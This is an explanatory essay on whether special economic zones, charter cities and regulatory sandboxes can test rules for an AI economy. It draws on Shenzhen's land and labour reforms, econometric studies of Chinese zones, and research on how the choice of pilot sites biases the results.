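# Special economic zones and charter cities as tests of rules for an AI economy

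## What are special economic zones, charter cities and regulatory sandboxes?

A special economic zone is a bounded area where a state applies different tax, trade, labour or business rules from those in the rest of the country. A charter city is a new city whose founding document gives it much of its own law and administration within a host state. A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator lets chosen firms test a product for a limited time under relaxed or adapted rules, and it needs no territory. Some governments, companies and theorists want to use these devices to try out rules for an economy in which AI does much of the work. A pilot is a trial of this kind, run in some places or on some people to inform a wider decision. Extending the policy to the whole country afterwards is called its roll-out.

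### The three forms compared

*Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the 2019 investment report by UNCTAD, the UN trade and development body, defines a zone as an area with a clear boundary, infrastructure support and a regulatory regime distinct from that of the rest of the economy. These rules usually cover customs and tax, and sometimes foreign ownership, land or employment. An ordinary industrial park does not qualify because national law applies there unchanged.

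On that definition, UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 zones in 147 economies in 2019, up from 79 in 1975, and it still cited that figure in *The Sustainability Practices of Special Economic Zones* (2024). *Special Economic Zones and How to Tax Them*, an International Monetary Fund staff note by Aliu, Mansour and Waerzeggers (2026), puts the number at over 6,000, citing a later UNCTAD publication. UNCTAD's *New global alliance of special economic zones to boost development* gives a figure of 7,000, but this adds up the members of several associations, one of which represents science parks, and most science parks have no special rules. "Over 6,000" is probably the best current figure, though no two counts use quite the same definition.

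Aliu and colleagues treat charter cities as one rare type of zone. The Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes them, stresses that most zones can offer little more than tax breaks and faster customs, usually for one industry, whereas a charter city would rewrite rules across all of administration and business. The institute also wants charter cities to cover at least 1,000 hectares and have a target population of 100,000.

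| | Special economic zone | Charter city | Regulatory sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the exemption | Parliament or government, by law or decree | The host state, by a special law | The regulator, within its existing powers |
| Which laws stay in force | All except listed tax, customs and business rules | The constitution, criminal law and treaties, plus whatever else the host's law lists | All except the rules relaxed for the test |
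| Who lives there | Often few people; workers commute in | Residents who chose to move there | Nobody; the firm's customers live elsewhere |
| Who can end it | The government, by repeal or expiry | The host state, perhaps at the price of compensation | The regulator, or the end date |
| Who evaluates it | No fixed body; sometimes a ministry or outside economists | No fixed body; often the developer and its backers | Usually the regulator that chose the firms |

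Some cases don't fit neatly into the table's categories. Shenzhen was a special economic zone and became a city of many millions. Honduras had to change its constitution before it could create its version of the charter city, according to Good Authority.

The power to end a trial is important in an experiment. Poland set up its zones for 20 years, extended them twice, and in 2018 passed a law that opened their tax advantages to qualifying investors anywhere in the country. The old zone permits run out at the end of 2026. UNCTAD attributes this roll-out less to test results than to unfairness to firms outside the zones and competition from neighbouring countries. Charter cities are designed to be harder to end. The Charter Cities Institute suggests that the founding law promise compensation for expropriation, including through international arbitration, and gives 50 years as an example of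 how long a city might run before moving to a more standard form of government. Investors need that assurance, but it would make it expensive for a government to stop a failed trial after three years.

### Romer's proposal and what became of it

The economist Paul Romer came up with the idea of charter cities. In his TED talk *Why the world needs charter cities*, Romer (2009) described a president who wanted to let the electricity company charge enough to make new connections profitable. Businesses and households that benefited from the subsidised price protested, and the old rule stayed. Romer proposed avoiding such deadlocks by trying new rules in new cities rather than changing the rules in existing places. A host government sets aside uninhabited land, a charter fixes the rules in advance, and only people who want to live under those rules move in. He chose cities because a village is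 too small to gain much from good rules, while changing a whole nation's rules gives nobody the chance to wait and see how they work.

Romer also wanted a foreign partner. People who finance ports and roads have to believe the rules will last, and some governments cannot credibly promise this alone, so another state would take over part of the administration. In his example, Cuba invites Canada to run a new city at Guantánamo Bay. Romer expected the charge of colonialism and answered that colonialism was bad because of its coercion and condescension, whereas both leaders and residents would choose to take part in a charter city. Fuller's *Charter Cities Basics* described a looser arrangement in which a host country supplies land, a source country supplies people and a guarantor makes sure everyone keeps to the charter. One country could play all three roles, as China did with Shenzhen, and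 a foreign guarantor could hand the city back after a referendum.

Later advocates dropped the guarantor. Host countries saw it as a threat to their sovereignty and rich countries had little interest in the job, according to *Why Charter Cities?*, a statement by Pronomos, a fund that invests in such cities. Romer's efforts in Madagascar and Honduras failed. According to *Local Governments Are Changing the World*, a Cato Unbound essay by Mark Lutter, an advocate of charter cities, Romer left the Honduran project in 2012 after an agency there had signed an agreement with a private company and a promised transparency commission had never legally existed. The usual model now pairs the host state with a private developer. In the Charter Cities Institute's version, the two sit on a council that appoints a city manager, and the developer acquires the land, builds the first infrastructure and carries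 most of the financial risk. By 2019, Romer instead wanted rich countries to acquire the land outright, according to Devpolicy's *Why charter cities have failed* (2019), a hostile account.

Romer had already argued against private operators in *Why I Wouldn't Live in a Privately Run City*, which pointed to universities and religious bodies that police their own members. He argued that they handle sexual assault poorly because the executives who decide which cases to pursue also have a reputation to protect, and that nobody could seriously think the threat of students transferring kept Penn State officials honest. In his view, such bodies lack an independent judiciary. Lutter replied in PanAm Post's *Why I Would Like to Live in a Privately Run City* (2014) that Romer was comparing private cities with an ideal of public justice that New York's police do not meet. He argued that an owner whose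 income depends on the value of the city's land has a strong incentive to keep its courts fair, because any hint of injustice would scare off investors.

Lutter's examples of private justice are mostly commercial, including medieval traders, international arbitration and credit card companies, while Romer's are crimes against people whose departure would do the institution little harm. An operator that depends on investors has good reason to treat them well, but that doesn't mean it will treat a cleaner or a patient as well.

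### Rules that a zone might try

Romer (2010), in *Technologies, Rules, and Progress*, argued that new technologies need new rules and that those rules tend to come late. For example, free access to the water did little harm when people fished with their bare hands, but nets made overfishing possible. Limits on the length of the season mostly failed to save the fish, and tradable catch quotas were introduced only after several fisheries had collapsed.

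The argument applies fairly directly to AI. AI programs now write software, answer medical and legal questions for the public and, in several cities, drive taxis with nobody at the wheel, often under laws whose drafters assumed a person would do the work. Choosing social arrangements for an AI economy mostly means answering legal questions, which a zone could answer differently from the country around it.

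A zone could test rules for who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a costly mistake. An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, such as ordering stock or negotiating with a supplier. The loss could fall on the business that used the agent, the firm that sold it or the company that trained the underlying model. A zone could place the whole loss on the business that used the agent, require insurance and see whether insurers will offer it. A zone could also test rules for the licensed professions, where the law reserves certain acts to doctors or lawyers. For example, it could let software renew prescriptions for a short list of conditions while a physician checks a sample of the renewals.

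A zone could allow delivery robots on its pavements and driverless cars on roads shared with human drivers. It could also go much further. A Slate article, excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Paul Romer's "charter cities" concept is referenced*, described a hypothetical charter city with autonomous vehicles as its only motorised transport. The two versions would test different things, because much of the difficulty of driving comes from other drivers.

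The remaining candidates concern taxes, income and working hours. A state that relies on taxing wages might test a tax on the output of automated production as well. It might also test paying every resident a regular income, financed from that tax or from land rents, or shortening the standard working week, on the theory that people should take some of the gains from automation as leisure.

Some of these rules suit zones better than others. Permission to use software or robots in ways that national law forbids is the kind of thing zones have always offered. A tax on automation would be an extra burden on firms, and zones have little practice in imposing those. Aliu and colleagues report that 64 per cent of zones exempt every firm inside from corporate income tax, at least for a time. However, zone operators have a reason to look for something new to offer. Cheap labour had been a large part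 of many zones' appeal, and UNCTAD noted in 2019 that robotics and digital technology were making it less important in the choice of a factory site.

### Attracting, demonstrating and measuring

A zone attracts investment when firms put money there that they would not otherwise have put into the country. This is hard to establish. Aliu and colleagues warn that a firm in a zone may have moved from nearby, and that companies shift profits into zones on paper. Even real investment is weak evidence about the effect of any single rule. Tax incentives under Costa Rica's free zone scheme played a part in Intel's decision to build a plant there, but the studies cited in the IMF note give more weight to political stability, low corruption and an educated workforce.

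Showing that a rule is workable is a separate achievement, and a single case can do it if officials administer the rule, courts apply it, and the disaster that opponents predicted does not occur. Romer's example is Stockholm, which charged drivers for entering the city centre at peak times during a seven-month trial. Most residents had opposed the charge in earlier polls, but afterwards 52 per cent voted to keep it. China's first zones did something similar on a larger scale. Chen, in *Change and continuity in special economic zones*, describes them as enclosed areas for institutions that the planned economy forbade, such as contractual employment, and treats this experimental purpose as much stronger in China than in the export zones of South Korea and Taiwan.

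Measuring a rule's effect requires comparing places or people under the rule with similar ones without it, preferably changing one thing at a time. Stockholm's officials expanded the bus service during the trial, which was politically sensible but makes it harder to isolate the effect of the charge. Zones nearly always change many things at once. The Charter Cities Institute measures success by a city's population, incomes, investment and land values, and by whether other places copy its reforms. A city could do well on all five measures without a government learning whether the city's liability rule had prevented any accidents.

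A selection effect is an error that arises because the places, firms or people in a pilot differ from those to whom the policy would later apply. Governments choose zone sites for economic reasons, so a zone in a depressed district may look less effective than it is, as the Charter Cities Institute concedes in *Industrial Policy and Special Economic Zones* (2022). Countries also differ in how many zones they build. Using data on over 500 African zones, Allen and Ge found in *Fragmenting Commercial Governance* (2026) that states with a weak rule of law tend to build more of them. Residents select themselves too. Romer suggested that a new city could charge drivers from the first day and avoid a close vote like Stockholm's, since people who disliked the idea need not come. This is a clever way to get the rule adopted, but the reactions of people who chose to live under it would not show how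 Stockholm's residents would react.

The exit option is the ability of residents or firms to leave a jurisdiction whose rules they dislike. It protects people from a bad experiment, but it also changes the result. If firms respond to a zone's tax on automated output by moving their machines a few kilometres away, the tax will raise almost nothing, even though a national tax would be harder to escape. Generous income payments would instead attract people who move in to collect them. Over time, people and firms gather where the rules suit them, which is called sorting.

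External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. Driverless cars might have very few accidents in a new city with wide roads and no human drivers, but even an accurate count of those accidents would be a poor guide to the cars' safety in an old port full of motorcycles. Existing research on zones has this weakness. Aliu and colleagues observe that most of it concerns the most successful zones, whose success often depended on local economic and political conditions.

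### The disagreement

Advocates of charter cities start from the harm a bad policy can do when it applies to a whole country at once. Pronomos compares charter cities to software development, in which engineers abandon what fails and extend what works. It contrasts this with China's collectivisation of farming in the late 1950s, which was imposed nationwide and made a famine worse. Romer argues that if people can opt in, a country doesn't have to persuade or coerce everyone, so it can try more rules, sooner. Lutter responded in 2014 to the objection that nobody knows whether such cities work by saying that nobody could know until someone had tried them.

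Critics doubt that the results would hold elsewhere. According to Cato Unbound's summary of his reply to Lutter, the development economist Lant Pritchett argued that a state with good institutions has no use for a charter city, while a state with bad ones will plunder or undermine it. He thought China was the only country in forty years where zones had worked. In the same exchange, Sarah Moser attributed China's success to demographic and geographic features that other countries lack, and noted that many new projects depend on illiberal regimes. Pritchett's argument is too simple for AI, because even a well-governed country can be unsure who should pay for an AI agent's mistakes. Allen and Ge's findings, which are harder to dismiss, imply that a zone with good commercial rules can weaken a leader's incentive to reform the rest of the country, because the investors the leader most wants to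 please already have what they need. A successful pilot could therefore make it less likely that its rules are extended to the rest of the country.

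## What did Shenzhen test, and how did it spread?

Shenzhen lies on the southern coast of China, and only a stream separates it from Hong Kong's New Territories. In 1980 the Chinese government created special economic zones there and in Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen. The Shenzhen zone covered 327.5 square kilometres, and its population grew from 71,400 before 1979 to just over a million at the end of 1990 (Zhu 1994, *Changing Land Policy and its Impact on Local Growth*). The zone was meant to try out a form of market economy and to prepare for the return of Hong Kong, then a British colony.

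Conservatives in the Communist Party thought that renting land to foreign companies and letting them use cheap Chinese labour meant selling out the country, according to *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities* (Alder, Shao and Zilibotti, 2013). As a compromise, reformers got four limited areas far from Beijing. Foreign firms there paid no tax for two years, 7.5 per cent for the next three and 15 per cent after that, compared with 33 per cent elsewhere. The leadership also quietly encouraged local officials to invent new rules, many of which were illegal in the rest of the country. The officials' careers depended on the outcome. According to *Heroes of the Special Zone* (2022), Shenzhen's leaders gave Deng Xiaoping and his allies living examples of a new kind of socialism while Chen Yun, a politburo member, was warning that the party's survival was at stake.

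Shenzhen therefore tested a package of tax privileges and a series of separate rules at the same time. One of those rules, on land, can be traced from the first study to the national constitution.

### From a leased plot to a constitutional amendment

From 1954 to 1984, users of urban land in China paid almost nothing for it. The state owned the land and handed out plots, and an enterprise with more than it needed had no reason to give any back. The 1982 constitution banned buying, selling or leasing land. Shenzhen introduced an annual land-use fee at about the same time, but many public bodies negotiated exemptions by pleading hardship.

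Beijing had not given Shenzhen enough money to build the zone's infrastructure, so the city looked to Hong Kong, where the government owned nearly all the land and earned a large income from selling leases. According to Our China Story's *Shenzhen transferred the first piece of state-owned land by agreement*, the city formed a research group in October 1986 and studied the system in Hong Kong the following month. By December it had a draft plan under which the state would still own the land, but users could buy the right to use a plot for a fixed period, by agreement, tender or auction, and could then transfer, rent out or mortgage that right.

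The first transfer took place in September 1987, on the 8th according to Our China Story and on the 9th according to Zhu. A local arm of a state aviation trading company paid 1.06 million yuan, or about 200 yuan per square metre, to use 5,321 square metres for 50 years. The two sides negotiated the price privately. Since both belonged to the state, the price was weak evidence of what a private buyer would pay, but the deal gave Shenzhen a working contract. The city then tried competitive tender, and on 1 December 1987 it held an auction.

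These sales risked violating the constitution. Zhu writes that Shenzhen's reformers decided to act first because the national debate about land had dragged on for so long. On 3 January 1988, Guangdong's provincial congress gave them legal cover with rules that allowed holders of land-use rights in the zone to lease, mortgage or bequeath those rights. On 12 April 1988, the National People's Congress amended the constitution to allow the transfer of land-use rights throughout China.

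The amendment came seven months after the first contract. In that time officials could learn that lawyers were able to draft such a lease, that somebody would pay for it, and that it did not provoke a serious political backlash, but not whether leasing led to better use of land, because hardly any buildings on the leased plots could have been finished.

The later evidence was mixed. By the end of 1990, only 6.3 per cent of all the land the zone had released had been sold commercially. Officials distrusted property developers and wanted cheap land to attract industry, so they kept giving plots to factories and existing state firms at far below the market price, and sometimes for free. About a third of the released land lay idle in 1990, including 56 per cent of the industrial land. Zhu concluded that most of the subsidy went to developers and property investors. But he had no comparison city,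 and some of his evidence could be read differently. Factory floor space per unit of land rose fivefold between 1983 and 1990. He took this as a sign that hoarders were squeezing out genuine users, but one would also expect denser building once land has a price.

Land sat idle mainly because of the discounts rather than leasing itself, and the discounts spread too. Two decades later, zones all over China were still using cheap land to attract investors. In Guizhou province, certified high-tech firms could pay as little as a quarter of the regular fee, according to *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies* (Lu, Wang and Zhu, 2019).

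### Labour contracts and wages

Under the planned economy, the state assigned workers to enterprises and set their pay. Shenzhen let employers hire on contract and compete for workers with wages, which created what Alder and colleagues call China's first labour market. The government later extended the practice to the rest of the country.

It was clear almost at once that employers would hire under such a rule, but it took much longer to find out whether workers could enforce their side of the contract. According to the Hong Kong labour rights group China Labour Bulletin, a report commissioned by the city government in about 2008, nearly thirty years after the zone opened, found that labour disputes were becoming more intense and better organised. Most were about unpaid wages, overtime, severance pay or social insurance, and the city drafted a new law on labour relations in response. An evaluation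 in 1985 would have counted the new jobs but missed most of these problems.

### Experimentation under hierarchy

The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann has given the best-known account of how local trials of this kind became national policy. He calls the process "experimentation under hierarchy", a way of making policy that legitimizes local initiative while the hierarchy keeps ultimate control (Heilmann 2008).

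*Maximum Tinkering under Uncertainty* (Heilmann, 2009) describes how local trials become national policy in China. National leaders announce broad priorities, usually without saying how to achieve them. A local official can then justify an unapproved trial as a search for ways to meet those priorities. Senior leaders protect or stop the trial depending on how useful they find the results. If they like the results, they promote the approach elsewhere. The party calls this going "from point to surface" and was already doing it during the revolution. The land reform fits this closely. National leaders had told the zones to use markets, Shenzhen sold a lease without clear authority, nobody in Beijing stopped it, and the national legislature then changed the law.

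Unlike a scientific experiment, this process has no comparison group, the rule can change during the trial, and the people who judge the result are politicians with a stake in it. Heilmann thinks this looseness is an advantage because the hardest part of reform is discovering which policies are possible. A government that knew its options and goals well enough to design a tidy experiment would, in his view, already have solved most of the problem. That is a good defence of tinkering as a way to find rules, but it doesn't help much with choosing between two rules that both seem to work.

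The process also depended on who stood to gain. Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, found that it worked well in sectors where political elites could profit from new private and foreign business. It largely failed to provide social goods, which would have needed active public supervision and strict enforcement from the centre. Reform of state enterprises was also slow. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, officials adjusted managers' incentives and company forms, while the enterprises kept their political protection and financial privileges. Bankruptcy rules threatened these established enterprises. Work on national rules began in 1983, according to the Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese think tank, but the Enterprise Bankruptcy Law dates from 2007. Land leasing, which brought money to local governments, took seven months to get from the first contract to a constitutional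 amendment.

Chen, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Bottom-Up Institutional Change and Growth in China*, put more weight on local initiative and dispute the picture of reform as a systematic programme of experiments directed from Beijing. They collected over 1.8 million events between 1976 and 2005 from the chronicles of 2,568 counties and similar districts, and used text analysis to match them to 25 major reforms. A reform scored as more "bottom-up" if counties adopted it before the centre approved it and if it spread gradually rather than jumping suddenly after an order. In a province where a new policy reached 10 per cent of the population, a one-standard-deviation rise in this score was associated with an extra 1.1 percentage points of growth in output per worker over three years. Much of the gain came from productivity (output not explained by extra workers and machinery), whereas centrally sponsored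 reforms worked mainly by raising investment.

These are correlations between provinces, and provinces with inventive officials may have grown faster for other reasons. Local governments also compiled the chronicles years later and may have given themselves too much credit. Still, the finding that bottom-up reforms tended to start in politically remote counties fits the decision to place the zones far from Beijing. The dispute with Heilmann is narrower than it looks, because he considers the distinction between bottom-up and top-down nearly meaningless in China, where most reforms had a strong element of both.

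It is less clear that China still works this way. Tsai and Lin (2022), in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, add a third element, "nationwide coordinated work", to his account of pilot projects and their diffusion. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* goes further. It examines two cities' attempts to attract foreign investment and argues that pressure from the top under Xi Jinping has made experimentation, once a choice, an obligation. An official who must run a trial has less freedom to report that it failed.

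### Measuring the effect of zone status

Zone status spread separately from the rules Shenzhen tested. The government opened 14 more coastal cities in 1984, and after Deng's southern tour of 1992 it extended similar privileges to inland provincial capitals. Local governments then created their own zones until China had 6,866, which an official investigation ending in 2006 cut to 1,568. The total had risen to 2,543 by the 2018 audit, according to *Location Is Everything*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS. The early zones were free to design institutions, but the later national ones received a standard package of lower taxes and customs duties, cheap land, freer labour contracts and special treatment on bank loans.

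Because cities got their zones in different years, economists can compare them. Alder and colleagues, whose study appeared in its final form in 2016, used data on 276 cities from 1988 to 2010. Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in a city's output after it receives a zone and subtracts the change over the same period in cities without one. In simplified form, they estimate

log GDP = city effect + province-and-year effect + α × zone + controls + error

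where "zone" is 0 until the city's first national-level zone and 1 from the following year. The city effect absorbs anything permanent about a city, such as a good harbour. The province-and-year effect absorbs anything that hits a whole province in one year, such as a flood. The controls are land area and population. What remains, α, is the estimated effect of the zone.

With these controls, output was about 13 per cent higher on average after a city received a zone. An estimate that lets the effect vary over time shows that it built up for about ten years and then levelled off at around 20 per cent, or slightly under 2 per cent of extra growth a year over that decade. Most of the increase came from investment in buildings and machinery. The whole sample showed some sign of higher productivity, but the estimate for the inland provinces was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

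Beijing may have given zones to cities that were already about to do well, so Alder and colleagues looked separately at inland provinces, where the main criterion for getting a zone was being a provincial capital. They found effects at least as large there. They also found no significant lead in the three years before a zone opened. Because prices could have distorted the results, they repeated the analysis with electricity use and with satellite images of city lights at night, and again found positive effects. Permanent advantages and province-wide shocks are therefore unlikely explanations. The method can't rule out the effects of a new airport or an unusually able mayor arriving in the same year as the zone, or losses in more distant cities. It also can't show which part of the policy package worked, because the national zones all received much the same one.

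The sample also leaves out Shenzhen and the other three original zones, which gained their status before the data begin. The 20 per cent is an estimate of what an ordinary city gained from a later version of Shenzhen's privileges. Shenzhen itself grew by 54 per cent a year between 1980 and 1984. Even allowing for its start from almost nothing, something other than an average zone effect must account for most of the difference.

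Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, compared municipalities that created zones in earlier rounds with those that did so later. Wang (2019) summarises the results in *Do Place-Based Policies Work?*. Creating a zone raised a municipality's foreign investment per head by 112 per cent on average, though neighbouring zones drew some of it away. Wages rose by more than the local cost of living. Early zones brought larger benefits and fewer distortions than late ones, which Wang attributes to late zones being close substitutes for existing ones. But the early municipalities also had better roads, ports and airports, which may explain part of the difference. If early zones did better because zones were scarce, a privilege that attracts investors to a single pilot city will attract fewer to each city once every city has it.

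Lu and colleagues studied a late wave in much more detail: the 682 zones founded between 2005 and 2008, nearly all of them provincial. They combined two economic censuses, covering over 3 million manufacturing firms, with data on which villages lay inside each zone. After two years, zone villages had 58 per cent more capital, 35 per cent more employment and 49 per cent more output than comparable villages outside. The results were similar when they compared only areas within a kilometre of a zone's boundary, so differences in climate, transport or regional demand are unlikely to explain them. The entry and exit of firms accounted for about 80 per cent of the change in capital and employment and 90 per cent of the change in output, while firms that had been there throughout barely improved.

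That last result makes it harder to use zones to test rules. If better rules made businesses work better, existing firms should have gained too. A zone that grows mainly through new firms may simply have attracted them, and the authors acknowledge that some founders might otherwise have started their firms elsewhere. Alder and colleagues also found that provincial zones had no significant effect on the output of whole cities. Both findings can be true, because growth in a few villages may be too small to detect in a city's total output, or may come at the expense of the rest of the city. Lu and colleagues checked nearby villages for losses and found small gains instead, but that check can't detect firms drawn from farther away.

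Their estimate of the programme's net benefit, US$15.62 billion over three years, is their least reliable number. They estimated that the zones had raised company profits and total wages by US$22.60 billion, then subtracted US$6.98 billion in lost corporate tax. The calculation leaves out the cost of roads and power lines, the discounts on land, and the losses of villagers whose land cities had taken at below-market prices. It also counts the entire increase in total wages in zone counties as a gain, although many of the workers would have earned something elsewhere. The true net benefit is probably much lower, though it could still be positive.

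### Hong Kong, migrants and Beijing

The main growth study does not include Shenzhen, so the rival explanations of its success need other evidence. The most obvious is that Hong Kong was next door and provided a market, a port and money. When Shenzhen could not afford to develop its land, public builders became developers and found partners with capital in Hong Kong, as Zhu describes. Hong Kong was also the model for Shenzhen's land reform.

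The other three original zones offer a rough test of whether the rules caused Shenzhen's growth, because they received the same tax terms and similar freedom in the same year. Zhuhai borders Macau, which was much smaller than Hong Kong. Xiamen faces Taiwan, and Shantou had strong family ties to Chinese communities abroad. None of them grew nearly as much as Shenzhen. Shantou is perhaps the most useful comparison, since it is in the same province as Shenzhen but had no rich city next to it. Four cities are too few for a statistical comparison, and they differed in other ways, but the gap in growth is hard to explain if the rules were the main cause.

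Migrant labour explains part of Shenzhen's growth. The city's population rose fourteenfold in little more than a decade, so it would have produced far more even if output per worker had stayed the same. Contract hiring contributed to this growth by making it easier for people to come. But the workers came from the rest of China, and a country that applies the same rule everywhere cannot expect every city to gain workers from the others.

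Beijing helped mostly by granting permission and tax concessions rather than money. This support was valuable because it gave investors reason to believe that the government would let the zone survive, and it let local officials take risks that might have ended their careers in another city. But political support does not guarantee good results. CSIS describes research on 110 Chinese industrial parks, about 70 per cent of which were associated with higher productivity in the surrounding area. Parks placed for political reasons brought smaller benefits.

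Reforms that local people began before the zones existed do little to explain Shenzhen's rise, but they reduce the share of China's growth that can be credited to the zones. The largest early reform let farming households keep what they produced beyond a quota. It started in Anhui and Sichuan, two inland provinces, and covered the whole country by the end of 1982. The national grain harvest rose by a third between 1978 and 1984. This reform spread without tax holidays, foreign investors or a boundary, which suggests that a zone is only one of several ways to try out a rule.

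Programmes in other countries show that a zone alone is not enough to produce another Shenzhen. India opened Asia's first export processing zone at Kandla in 1965, fifteen years before Shenzhen, but no comparable city grew up around it. According to Wang, governments have found the successes of East Asia and Latin America hard to repeat, particularly in Africa. One difference, noted in Chen's history of zones, is that China's first zones were much larger than earlier export zones and lay in or near existing cities. A fenced-off factory estate can test a customs procedure but not a market in land or housing, because hardly anyone lives there.

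Even so, a later Indian policy had some of the same measured results as China's zones. Lu and colleagues cite Chaurey's research on a scheme that gave tax incentives to firms in particular parts of India. Employment, output, capital and the number of firms all rose sharply, and Chaurey found no sign that firms had moved in from neighbouring areas. A tax break can evidently produce such results without the other rules of a Chinese zone.

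### What belonged to the rule and what to the place

The separation of land ownership from land use could be applied outside Shenzhen because the contract was simple and local governments everywhere wanted the income. It had worked in Hong Kong under British administration, it worked as a legal device in Shenzhen under the Communist Party, and it then became law for cities with neither a border nor a port. But the prices of Shenzhen's leases depended on its location, and an inland city would have been badly wrong to count on those prices to pay for its roads.

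Other cities could likewise repeat only part of Shenzhen's experience with labour reform. Shenzhen showed that a socialist state could let employers hire on contract, and other cities could copy that. But nearly a million people came because it was one of the few places in China where they could find such jobs. The rest of the country could learn even less from the low tax rate, because much of its appeal was that foreign firms paid 33 per cent elsewhere.

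Shenzhen's method would probably suit some AI rules better than others. Permission for a delivery robot or an automated pharmacy resembles the land lease, because officials would soon see whether businesses use it and whether anything goes badly wrong. A rule on who pays when an AI agent causes a loss is more like bankruptcy law, because serious cases may be rare, courts take years to settle them, and powerful companies stand to lose from some of the answers. *Explaining Policy Failure in China* finds that the country's hierarchical form of experimentation appears less robust in complex and ambiguous sectors, and AI liability is both complex and ambiguous. The choice of sites would add to the difficulty, because over 80 per cent of the Chinese trials since 1980 examined in *Policy Experimentation in China* took place in economically more advanced localities.

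## How does the choice of place distort a pilot's results?

A pilot's results can be accurate for its sites and still mislead the government that ordered it, because the policy may work better there than it would elsewhere. The sites may be richer than the rest of the country, as most Chinese pilot sites were, or local officials may try harder during a trial than they will once the policy is routine.

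### The error as a formula

Suppose a policy's effect in any place depends on how prosperous the place is and how much effort its officials make:

effect = a + b × (local prosperity) + c × (official effort)

The number b is the extra effect that comes with each unit of prosperity, and c is the extra effect of each unit of effort. It helps to count both from the national average, so that an ordinary district scores zero on each. Then a is the effect in an ordinary district, which is also the average effect of a national roll-out. A pilot instead shows the average effect in its own sites. Subtracting one from the other removes a and leaves the pilot's error:

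error = b × (prosperity gap) + c × (effort gap)

Each gap is the average for the pilot sites minus the average for the country.

In an invented example, a government offers office workers who have lost their jobs to automation an AI tutor that retrains them and suggests vacancies. In an average district, the scheme would raise the share who find work within a year by 2 percentage points. The government tries it in districts where incomes are 30 per cent above the national average. Richer districts have more vacancies, and every 10 per cent of extra income adds 1 point to the effect, so the choice of sites adds 3 points. Officials there know that the minister is watching, so they spend 10 per cent more than they would on a routine programme, which adds another point. The pilot shows a gain of 6 points (2 + 3 + 1). If the scheme pays for itself only at 4 points or more, the government will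 adopt it nationally and lose money, because the gain in an average district is only 2 points.

The 6 points in this example are the scheme's true effect in the pilot districts, so a comparison group inside those districts would show the same effect. Adding more districts of the same kind would only make the government more confident in the wrong number. A mixture of rich and poor districts would be more useful, since it would let the government estimate b and subtract the 3 points. Effort is harder to correct for because no statistical office publishes figures on it.

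The formula is a simplification. Prosperity and effort may reinforce each other, in which case their contributions don't simply add up. A programme's effect can also change with its size. A few hundred retrained workers might easily find jobs in a pilot district, while a few hundred thousand across the country would compete with one another for work.

### Where China held its trials

Shaoda Wang and David Yang estimated both gaps for China in *Policy Experimentation in China*. They searched a database of government documents for the Chinese terms for "experimentation points" and "experimental zones" and found 19,812 documents from 1980 to 2020. They identified 633 trials from these documents, started by 98 central ministries and commissions. The average trial had 19 sites and lasted a little over two years. Slightly more than half of the completed trials led to a national policy. Most of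 the others stopped expanding, and ministries explicitly cancelled very few.

These figures come from the 2021 working paper. The version published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in July 2025 has the same three main findings: unrepresentative sites, extra effort during trials, and a central government that doesn't fully allow for either. Its abstract replaces "more than 80%" of trials with "most", and the exact numbers may have changed in revision.

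For each trial, Wang and Yang compared output per head in the chosen sites and in places that did not take part, using figures from the year before the trial. The sites were richer on average in 80.7 per cent of trials, compared with about 50 per cent if they had been chosen at random. The difference was statistically significant at the 10 per cent level in about half of the trials, compared with about a tenth expected by chance. For trials in cities or counties, they compared the sites only with other places in the same province, so the results leave out most of the difference between the rich coast and the poor interior.

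The preference for rich places went against the central government's stated policy. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates many of the trials, had told ministries that sites should be fairly representative. Wang and Yang considered several legitimate reasons for the departure. The bias was stronger for policies whose future was uncertain, which counts against the idea that ministries used rich sites mainly as showcases for policies they had already decided to adopt. Simple and complex trials differed little in how unusual their sites were, although the paper's text and table disagree about which had the more unusual ones. This counts against the idea that ministries chose rich places because only they could manage complicated trials. Wang and Yang also simulated a government that cared only about getting good results from the trial itself. Fewer than 5 per cent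 of the best designs for that government favoured rich places even mildly.

Career motives explain more of the choice of sites. Local politicians who took part in a successful trial were 22.3 per cent more likely to be promoted, while a failed trial brought no comparable benefit. Cities joined more trials when their leaders were far from retirement and could still be promoted. A province also received 28.8 per cent more trials from a ministry after someone who had worked in that province became the minister. The central government avoided places with recent protests, presumably to keep a reform from causing more trouble there. Conflicts of interest between levels of government account for nearly half of the bias towards richer sites.

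The bias was stronger when local governments could volunteer than when the central government assigned the sites. *Site Selection and External Validity in Observational and Experimental Settings* (Ahlin, 2023) analyses a similar problem, in which an experimenter has to find a willing site for a potentially risky treatment. If a place agrees only when it expects to benefit, even a well-run randomised trial can give the wrong answer for the whole population. The problem is acute for charter cities because a host state has to volunteer territory and some of its legal authority.

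### Extra effort and misread results

Wang and Yang measured effort by matching each trial to one of six categories of county spending, such as agriculture or infrastructure. They checked whether spending in that category rose when a county joined the trial, relative to the county's other spending and to the same category elsewhere. It rose by about 5 per cent, and by more where politicians had stronger career incentives. When a policy later went national, the counties that had not taken part in the trial showed no such increase. The pilot sites had therefore tested a better-funded version of the policy than the rest of the country received.

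A pilot's accounts record the money spent on it but not the other effort that goes into it. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) used China's regular transfers of officials between cities to separate the influence of the official from that of the place. Differences between officials explained five times as much of the variation in policy innovation as differences between places. Adoption of a policy fell by about 40 per cent as soon as the politician who had created it left office. These results cover how policies are invented and spread, not how well they work, but they suggest that a pilot often depends on a particular person who wants it to succeed, and a national roll-out can't supply such a person in every county.

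A central government that knew all this could discount the results and still reach the right decision. To test whether Beijing did, Wang and Yang looked for events that improved conditions in a pilot site but had nothing to do with the policy, such as a windfall from land. A county earns more from converting farmland when it has plenty of land suitable for building and national interest rates are favourable, and neither depends on, say, a trial of crop insurance. They estimate that if a pilot county's land revenue doubled for such reasons, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national. Any visible effect from luck in a single county is striking, since the average trial had 19 sites.

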